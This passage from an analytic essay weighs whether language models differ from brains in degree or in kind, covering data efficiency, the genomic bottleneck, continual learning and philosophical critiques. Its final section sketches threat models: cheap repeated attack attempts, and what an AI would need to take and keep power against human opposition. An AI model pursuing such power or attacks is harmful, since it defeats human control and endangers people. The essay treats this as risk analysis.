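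Imitating childhood more closely has not helped much so far. Thirteen of the 31 teams in the first challenge tried training their networks on easier material first, and most saw no consistent improvement.

### Whether sight and sound make up the difference

A common reply is that counting words leaves out most of a child's experience. LeCun's slides give a calculation. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 5.8 × 10^7 seconds. With two million fibres in the two optic nerves, each carrying about 10 bytes a second, the child has received

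5.8 × 10^7 × 2 × 10^6 × 10 ≈ 10^15 bytes

through the eyes alone. The K2 flagship's pretraining text comes to about 3.4 × 10^13 bytes, so the child has received some 30 times as much data.

However, most of those bytes repeat what came before. A child who looks at a wall for a minute receives over a billion bytes and learns almost nothing. Children born blind also learn to speak fluently, sometimes after a slow start, so learning language can't require all that visual data. They still have touch, hearing and people who respond to them, which a text-only model lacks.

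A network can learn the meanings of words from video paired with speech. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained one on 61 hours of video from a camera on one child's head and what people said at the time. Given a word and four pictures, the network chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* extended the method to over 500 hours of video from three children and got similar results with several kinds of network.

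But nobody has shown that adding images makes networks learn language much more efficiently. In the first BabyLM challenge, entries that used images, sound or music did not reliably do better. Gul and colleagues report that no later entry in the category for images and text beat the organisers' baselines. These results are weak evidence against the reply, because captioned photographs are a poor substitute for handling a cup while someone talks about it, and current designs may use such data badly. *Baby Scale* (2026) suggests that other senses might matter most for learning meaning and knowledge of the world. Models trained on transcripts of what individual children heard improved acceptably on grammar as the data grew, but in those two areas they improved less than models trained on synthetic text.

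### What evolution could have passed on

The other common reply is that a child doesn't start from nothing, because evolution did the pretraining. A colt can walk within hours of birth, far too soon to have learned it by trial and error. Zador (2019) argued in *A critique of pure learning* that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning. Animals are born with highly structured brains, which let them learn quickly.

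But the genome is too small to list the brain's connections. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which can hold 2 bits, so its capacity is

3 × 10^9 × 2 / 8 ≈ 750 million bytes, or 0.75 gigabytes.

Storing just the strengths of 10^14 synapses would take nearly 60 terabytes, almost 80,000 times as much as the genome can hold, and storing the wiring would take even more. Zador calls this limit the "genomic bottleneck". The genome has to encode the plan for a brain as a short set of rules, such as which types of cell connect to which and when a synapse should get stronger. The rules can also specify drives, such as a taste for sugar, but not the irregular verbs of English or the layout of a city.

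The K2 flagship's parameters take up about a thousand times as much space as the human genome. So evolution can't have filled in parameter values for children, as pretraining does for a model. Its role was closer to designing a network and its training procedure. Engineers' designs for these are also short. Karpathy's working language model, for instance, took 200 lines of code.

A small genome may even be an advantage. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, a follow-up from Zador's group, treats evolution as an outer loop around each animal's learning. Compressing the wiring into a small genome pushes evolution toward simple circuits that the brain can reuse and adapt to new conditions.

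The bottleneck still leaves room for some innate knowledge. At 16 bits each, 0.75 gigabytes could hold 375 million parameters, three times as many as the smallest GPT-2. Most of the genome has other uses or none, but a child could well inherit a tendency to notice faces, or to expect objects to persist when they go out of sight. Evolution might therefore explain where children's efficiency came from, but the efficiency is still real. Children learn their own language from a tiny fraction of the text that language models are trained on, using a better learning procedure than any that developers now have. Developers may find such a procedure much faster than evolution did, or they may never find one.

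### Learning after training

People also keep learning throughout life, whereas a model's parameters stay fixed once training ends. The model can still learn within its context, the text it can read at one time. If a user explains that an office sends its invoices to Maria on Fridays, the model can apply this for the rest of the conversation. It can also use an invented word correctly after one definition, which looks much like the preschooler's success with "ibex". The ability to learn in context usually appears only in models trained on much more text than a child hears, and Gul and colleagues say it is hard to produce in models as small as those in BabyLM.

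When the conversation ends, the model loses what it learned unless software saves it. Many products store notes and add the relevant ones to later conversations. This works well for facts, like a person's name, and less well for skills. In 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared relying on such notes to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once and then giving written notes to the next student, who couldn't learn to play just by reading them, however good they were.

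Adjusting a model's parameters to teach it new facts tends to damage what it already knows, because the same parameters contribute to many abilities. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then tested it on a standard set of other factual questions. After ordinary fine-tuning of all the parameters, its score fell by 89%. They also gave a model a large table of memory slots and updated only the slots it used much more for the new facts than for ordinary text. This model learned the new facts equally well, and its score fell by only 11%.

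The same year, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues had a model write its own study material. The model read a passage and wrote down some implications of the text, and the researchers fine-tuned it on these notes. They then used reinforcement learning to train it to write the kind of notes that led to better answers. The model correctly answered 47% of questions about passages it could no longer see, compared with 33.5% after fine-tuning on the passages themselves. But it forgot earlier passages as it studied new ones.

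In 2025, Arnuv Tandon and colleagues had a model with 3 billion parameters adjust some of them while processing a long text. It predicted the text about as well as a standard transformer and ran 2.7 times faster at 128,000 tokens, but it was much worse at finding an exact detail from earlier in the text. In 2026, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues gave one copy of a model a demonstration of a new skill and trained another copy to match its behaviour without the demonstration. A single model could learn several skills one after another this way without getting worse at the earlier ones.

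These are real advances, but the experiments used fairly small models and a limited series of lessons, not years of varied work. Brains seem to handle the same problem by storing new events quickly in the hippocampus and slowly transferring some of them to the cortex, partly during sleep. Continual learning would also create a safety problem, because the model would keep changing after people had tested it.

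### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton thinks the source of the data is a problem as well as the amount. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that language models learn what people have said, not what happens as a result of their own actions. A baby who pushes a cup off the table sees it fall and can revise what she expected, while a model in pretraining only reads that cups fall. Sutton also thinks the model has no basis for telling a right action from a wrong one, because the text shows what somebody wrote next but not whether writing it was a good idea.

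Reinforcement learning partly answers this, because it trains a model on the results of its own attempts. Sutton himself gives an example in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, his 2025 essay with David Silver. DeepMind's AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by trial and error. Sutton can reply that such training covers only a few fields where a program can check the result, and that it ends before people start using the model. The second point seems to be his best, because it applies even to models trained mostly by reinforcement.

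Patel replied that imitation and experience work together. A model that has already learned from text can sometimes solve a hard problem by chance, which gives reinforcement learning a success to build on, whereas a network with random parameters might never succeed. People also depend heavily on what others tell them, such as which mushrooms are deadly. Sutton objected that imitation is a small addition to the trial-and-error learning that humans share with other animals. This may be true of learning to walk, but it is hard to believe that people learn chemistry or law mostly by trial and error.

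Karpathy replied in an October 2025 essay that animals don't learn everything from experience either. A newborn zebra runs soon after birth because evolution prepared its brain, and he called pretraining a crude substitute for that preparation. The genomic bottleneck weakens his comparison, since evolution passes on a short plan while pretraining fills in billions of parameters. But he is right that a practical learner needs a good starting point.

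Experiments with small models have had mixed results on how much feedback helps. In *Once Upon a Time* (2025), a small model wrote stories and received scores from a larger one, Llama 3.1 8B. Its storytelling improved as much from a million words of this practice as from 410 million words of next-word prediction. However, the larger model had learned from trillions of tokens, and its scores passed some of what it had learned to the small model. Gul and colleagues report that no entry trained through interaction beat the best entries trained on text alone on BabyLM's broader tests.

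### How far the brain is itself a predictor

The contrast between people and models would be smaller if the brain also learned by prediction. According to the theory of predictive coding, each level of the brain predicts the signals from the level below, and the lower level passes up only the errors. If a higher area predicts a brightness of 10 and the eye detects 12, only the difference of 2 is sent up. The higher area uses this error to correct its current estimate and, over time, to adjust its synapses. This resembles training a network to reduce its loss, although the brain predicts sights and sounds as well as words. Neuroscientists still dispute how widely the theory applies.

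The evidence that people predict language is strong. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, which they calculate from the word's probability in the same way as a language model's loss. *What's Surprising About Surprisal*, a review, calls it a robust predictor of brain activity and behaviour. For example, people read more slowly when a word has high surprisal. When people listen to audiobooks, their brain responses also depend on how well the context predicts the grammar, meaning and individual speech sounds.

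Language models can match brain recordings in more detail. HealthDay's *Study Finds Human Language Processing Mirrors How AI Understands Words* (2026) describes an experiment in which people listened to a story. A model's earlier layers best matched the brain's early responses to each word, and its deeper layers matched the later ones. Such matches don't establish that brains and models obey identical mathematical laws, which El Ezzi suggested when describing another 2026 study. Two weather forecasters may agree closely because both forecast well, even if one uses a physical simulation and the other uses old records.

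*Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) also gives evidence that brains and models work differently, since better models would otherwise be expected to match the brain better. A likely reason for the result is that large models have read so much that they easily predict rare words and names that surprise people. In 2024 Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on about 100 million words already matched brain responses to sentences nearly as well as models could, so training on trillions more tokens adds little to the match.

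In *Human brains track who did what to whom*, Dolan (2026) reports on a brain-imaging study that used sentences like "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", which share all their words. When only the word order determined the meaning, language models organised the sentences quite differently from people. The models may still be able to answer who bit whom, because a system can use information correctly even if it represents it in an unusual form.

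A 2026 study in Nature Neuroscience by Nai Ding and colleagues suggests that the brain gives prediction more priority at some points in a sentence than at others. In "the old man from next door sold his boat", the first six words form a phrase. ESI (2026), the neuroscience institute in Frankfurt where some of the researchers work, reports that people predict words better within such phrases than across their boundaries. The first word of a new phrase is harder for any system to predict, so lower accuracy there would be weak evidence on its own that the brain gives prediction less priority. Ding goes further in IBM's *Why the human brain may hold the key to cheaper, smarter AI*, saying that the brain "sometimes sacrifices next word prediction" at these boundaries. He thinks it is compressing the finished phrase into a single unit, which takes effort but leaves less to hold in working memory.

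According to ESI's account, the brain is therefore not a next-word-prediction machine. That is right if it means the brain isn't designed only to predict the next word, but the same experiments found that people do predict words within phrases. A transformer doesn't face the same trade-off, because it can keep every earlier token in its context and uses the same number of layers for each prediction. It has less need to condense what it has read, which may be one reason it can learn in a way that needs so much more text than people need.

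## Whether the gap is one of degree or of kind

Models are behind people on some quantitative measures, such as how much text they need, and ahead on others, such as how much computation goes into training them. But many people who think dangerous AI is far off base their view on a difference in kind. They think the brain has something that models lack and that scaling won't supply.

The gap is one of degree if more of what models already have, such as parameters, data and computing power, would close it. It is one of kind if models would still lack some necessary component however much more of these developers added. We can't tell from either description how long the gap will take to close. More petrol won't start a car that has no spark plugs, but a mechanic can fix it in minutes.

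A change of quantity can also produce a new kind of behaviour, as the physicist Philip Anderson argued in his 1972 essay "More Is Different". A lump of uranium is a simple example. Suppose each atom that splits causes k others to split, on average. If k is below 1, one split leads to a total of

1 / (1 − k)

splits, which is 10 if k is 0.9 and 100 if k is 0.99. Once k reaches 1, the expected total has no limit, and the metal may explode. Adding uranium raises k because fewer neutrons escape through the surface. So we can't infer from a striking difference in behaviour that a component is missing. Nor can we assume that adding more will help, since a heap of sand never explodes, however large it gets.

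By these definitions, the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-6 Astra was partly one of kind. GPT-3 had no reinforcement learning and no scaffold, and more pretraining might never have made up for that. Developers closed that gap in six years. Current models also lack the ability to keep learning after training, which has proved much harder to add.

### Chemistry, cell types and continuous signals

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a logic device that either turns on or doesn't and argued that networks of such devices could perform simple calculations. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces artificial networks to this simplification and contrasts them with the great variety of cells in a real brain. Critics argue that the details McCulloch and Pitts left out are essential to how the brain works.

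In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, the philosopher Chirimuuta (2026) argues that the brain's material matters. A spike usually ends with the release of a chemical at a synapse, and what the chemical does depends on the shapes of particular molecules. Her opponents think the material doesn't matter. Gualtiero Piccinini points to artificial networks that model the visual system well, and Zoe Drayson argues that computing means carrying out a formal procedure, which many materials can do. Chirimuuta answers that nobody has shown that the brain carries out a formal procedure. Neuroscientists' equations simplify the brain as a map simplifies a landscape, and describing the brain with equations doesn't show that it carries them out.

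Chirimuuta asks what is feasible rather than what is possible in principle. Digital computers ignore most properties of the material they run on, which lets the same program run on many machines but uses extra energy. Brains did not need to evolve this portability, so they probably exploit the properties of living cells. Similarly, the lens of an eye focuses light without calculating anything. Chirimuuta concludes that human-like general AI will not happen without dramatic breakthroughs in bioengineering or in new inorganic ways of computing.

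Chirimuuta's account of evolution is plausible, but it shows only that imitating the brain's processes in silicon would be inefficient. A machine might do the same task by a method that suits silicon better. She also cites a comparison between the brain's 17 watts and a computing cluster's 2 megawatts, but a large model seems to use roughly as much power per conversation as a person. Her claim is more convincing for the brain's combination of adaptability, robustness and low energy use, which no machine has matched.

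A popular version of the argument is weaker. Olkowski, in *The brain is not a computer*, holds that the brain's chemical signals are too complex, too slow and too involved with the body to reduce to yes-or-no logic. But computers represent graded quantities by combining yes-or-no digits, and 16 of them give 65,536 levels. Continuous signals don't hold unlimited information either, because they are noisy. By a standard formula of Shannon's, one measurement of a signal carries at most

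½ × log₂(1 + S/N)

bits, where S is the power of the signal and N that of the noise. If the signal is 100 times as strong as the noise, that is 3.3 bits. Slow signals, as Carlsmith noted, are also cheap to simulate. Most of Olkowski's article is about consciousness, which she connects with emotion and the brainstem. She could be right about that without it limiting what machines can do.

Drugs are better evidence that the details matter. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) points out that psychoactive substances impair thinking by disturbing only part of the brain's functioning. This shows that human thinking depends on the brain's chemistry, but not that all thinking must. Water in the fuel tank will stop a petrol car, but an electric car doesn't need petrol. To establish a gap of kind, critics would have to name an ability that no system could have without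 that chemistry.

### Landgrebe and Smith's argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith's main argument is that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible, although they accept that the mind is physical. They distinguish logic systems, whose behaviour we can capture in explicit equations, from complex systems such as organisms, societies and the weather. A complex system exchanges energy with its surroundings, its parts and their interactions change, and it has no stable set of possible states. They argue that computers can only run mathematical models, and that nobody can construct an adequate model of a complex system. Since human intelligence comes from such a system and operates among others, they conclude that no program can reproduce it. They allow in *Why machines do not understand* (2023) that a machine can partly emulate a mind, as a forecast partly emulates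 the weather.

The argument's main technical claim is that complex systems are not ergodic. In an ergodic process, following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble devised by the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average across players grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who wins half the time loses about 5% a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95. After 100 rounds, the typical player who started with $100 has 52 cents, while the average is over $13,000 because a few players win enormous sums.

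This matters for machine learning because a low error in training guarantees a low error later only if the later data come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that in human life the later data never do. They are right that the guarantee then fails, but a system can do well without one. Brains have no such guarantee either, because evolution and experience also supply only samples of the past. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain still responds adequately to such processes "without any preparation". If so, the brain manages without an adequate model of those processes, and Landgrebe and Smith would need to explain why a program couldn't.

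The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, develops this objection by setting out what he calls the coping argument.

1. Computation cannot adequately model some complex systems.
2. People cope with such systems.
3. If brains were computers, people could cope only by adequately modelling some of them.
4. So brains are not computers.

In Simon's wording, a model is adequate if its predictions are accurate enough for the purpose at hand. Landgrebe and Smith deny that the argument is theirs.

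Simon accepts the first premise for the sake of argument, though he notes that approximation often works. The equations for several bodies attracting each other usually have no exact solution, yet NASA landed a spacecraft on an asteroid 200 million miles away and brought samples home. Simon's main objection is that "cope" is ambiguous. If it means doing as well as someone who had adequate models, people don't cope. They can't tell whether it will rain on their street at three o'clock a month from now, so they pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella, and most investors fail to beat the stock market. If coping only means getting by like this, people do cope, but the third premise is false, because getting by takes rules of thumb, which computers can follow.

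On Simon's reading, their book also argues that no program can model the brain well enough to emulate it, because the brain is a complex system, and that the brain therefore isn't a computer. He replies that this confuses modelling one particular brain with building another system of the same general type. Nobody can predict exactly which houses a hurricane will hit, but a computer can simulate a realistic hurricane. Likewise, a program might have human-level intelligence without making every choice Simon would make, or even passing for human. The SP-1200, a drum machine of the 1980s, couldn't reproduce a drummer's fine timing, but people made music with it.

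This defeats the argument that machines can't be intelligent because they can't fully model complex systems. It doesn't show that developers will succeed, and Simon doesn't claim it does. Landgrebe and Smith are also right about two common replies to their position. Some physicists hold that a computer could in principle simulate any finite physical system, including a brain, but nobody could measure the state of a brain's roughly 10^26 particles. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain, but not that training will find the right parameters, so experiments have to determine what training does find.

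Landgrebe and Smith dispute the benchmark evidence. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, after an audit of 138 problems found material flaws in 59.4% of them and signs that models had seen some solutions in training. Leading models scored over 70% on that test but about 23% on SWE-bench Pro when it was released. SWE-bench Pro was built to limit such leaks, though its tasks were also harder. Landgrebe and Smith concede that a flawed test doesn't show that an ability is absent, but they predict that models will fail tests that use continually renewed material withheld from training. ARC-AGI-3's games come fairly close to this description, and models' scores on them rose steeply within months. Landgrebe and Smith could defend their prediction by answering that a game with fixed rules is a logic system, but the prediction would then apply only to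 much messier tasks.

### The claim that learning human-like cognition is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue for a different barrier. They claim to have proved that no feasible amount of computation could produce human-like cognition by learning from data. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes, each pairing a situation with what someone did in it. She has to find a program A, no longer than a set limit, that satisfies

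Pr[A(s) is acceptable] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation, B is the set of possible behaviours, B_s is the set of those acceptable in s, and ε(n) is a margin that may shrink, but not too fast, as the situations' length n grows. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours are acceptable, random choice succeeds 5% of the time, and the program has to succeed only slightly more often.

The proof relies on another problem that mathematicians have shown to be intractable. A source produces yes-or-no questions and their answers. Either some short program predicts every answer, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the task is to determine which. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast general method of learning, she could train a program on the source's examples and test it on new ones. If the program beat chance, she would know that the answers were predictable. Her method would therefore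 solve an intractable problem, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method can exist.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024) found the error. The conclusion is about learning from examples of human behaviour, but the proof requires a method that can learn from any source of examples that a computer can generate quickly. Those sources include cryptographic functions, which scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn to reverse them from examples. Human behaviour is much more regular. For example, people mostly follow the rules of chess when they play it and the rules of grammar when they write.

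Guerzhoy shows that the same proof would imply that it is intractable to learn to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection. Networks have done this since 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones. It establishes only that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew. A method can still suit a particular kind of data, as photo-sorting networks suit natural images.

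One could try to repair the proof by noting that people sometimes encrypt things themselves, so some examples of their behaviour are unlearnable. Guerzhoy answers that people do long calculations on paper, and that learning may become easy if the examples include the written steps. If the examples leave out a secret key, the output is unpredictable, but not in a way that is interesting for understanding intelligence.

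Children acquire a great deal of human behaviour from examples and practice, which is some evidence that learning human-like behaviour is feasible, though Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved it. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that children inherit most of what matters. But the genomic bottleneck, the limit on how much information a genome can carry, keeps that inheritance small, and developers might find a substitute for it.

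### Evidence for a gap of degree

None of these arguments establishes a gap of kind, but that isn't evidence for a gap of degree. The case for a gap of degree is that abilities that seemed to need new machinery have appeared in transformers without it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose rhymes in advance, although nobody had built in a planner. The ability to learn from context likewise appeared as developers trained models on more text.

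Scale does not fix every weakness, however. When Sinha and colleagues filled a model's record with wrong answers, larger models still made more mistakes as a result, while models trained by reinforcement to reason first did not. That gap was one of kind by the definition above, and a new type of training closed it. More text has also not made models learn as efficiently as children. There are several gaps, and some may be of degree while others are of kind.

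### Reaching the same ability by another route

A third position is that resemblance to the brain is irrelevant because different mechanisms can produce the same ability. The philosopher Pelczar defends a strong version of this position in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, arguing that a system has the same cognitive properties as a human brain if its outputs depend on its inputs in the same way, whatever happens in between. Most philosophers who define the mind by its functions also require the internal processing to be similar.

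The standard test case is Blockhead, an imaginary body controlled by a computer that only looks things up. At each moment the computer finds the current sensory input in a spreadsheet, reads off the corresponding movement and opens the next sheet. The entries make the body behave exactly as the original person would. Pelczar's position implies that Blockhead thinks, which many people find absurd.

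Blockhead would have every human ability by stipulation, whether or not it thinks. Pelczar's view is therefore much easier to accept about what a machine can do than about minds. But nobody could build Blockhead. A table with an entry for every possible 100-token text, from a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, would need about 10^540 rows, and the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. A real system with such abilities has to compute its responses, though not necessarily in the way a brain does.

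Internal structure is still evidence of how a system will generalise, because two systems can give the same answers on every test and then behave differently in a new situation. This happened with networks trained on Manhattan taxi routes when detours took them off familiar paths. If a machine worked like a brain inside, we would have more reason to expect it to generalise like one.

The premise that human-level ability requires brain-level complexity is false for arithmetic. The Intel 4004, a 1971 chip designed for a desk calculator, had about 2,300 transistors, and calculators built with such chips were far faster and more accurate than people. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, though it could do nothing but play chess. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had guessed in 1979 that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally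 intelligent. Deep Blue instead won by examining some 200 million positions a second, which no human player could do.

Language is a harder test because it draws on so much other knowledge. Models now write fluently and answer questions on most subjects, with far fewer parameters than the brain has synapses. The premise was about ability, so models can meet this test without using language exactly as people do.

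Models' failures don't support the premise either. Robots still struggle with household chores, but bees show that skilled movement doesn't always require a brain as complex as ours. Models also fail at many research tasks that would take a person several hours, and they don't accumulate experience on the job as an employee does. These failures could come from unsuitable training or a missing component rather than too little complexity.

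The premise may still hold in a narrower form, that combining the whole range of human abilities in one system requires something like the brain's complexity. This is unrefuted because no machine has yet matched that range, but nobody has given a good reason to believe it, since the brain shows only one way to combine those abilities.

### Whether danger requires closing the gap

A limitation protects people from a particular harm only if causing that harm requires the missing ability. The smallpox virus has about 200 genes and no brain, yet it killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century. A model that can't load a dishwasher may still be able to break into a computer network, and if a plan involves physical work, a human accomplice can do it.

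A model's unreliability also gives only limited protection against attacks. If an attack succeeds 5% of the time, 50 independent attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are often not independent, because a model may fail every time for the same reason, and early failures can alert defenders. But an attacker who can run many copies cheaply doesn't need a model as dependable as a skilled person.

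Some dangers depend more on closing the gap. A system that tried to take and keep power against human opposition would have to maintain its hardware, respond to new countermeasures and probably learn over months or years. Weaknesses in continual learning and physical skill would greatly hinder it, at least until it found people or other machines to make up for them.

Even a permanent limit on what computers can model would not rule out this danger. Simon points out that machines with such a limit could still outperform people at many of the tasks involved in gaining power. People can't predict the weather a month ahead or model a society accurately, but they have far more control over the future of chimpanzees than chimpanzees do.
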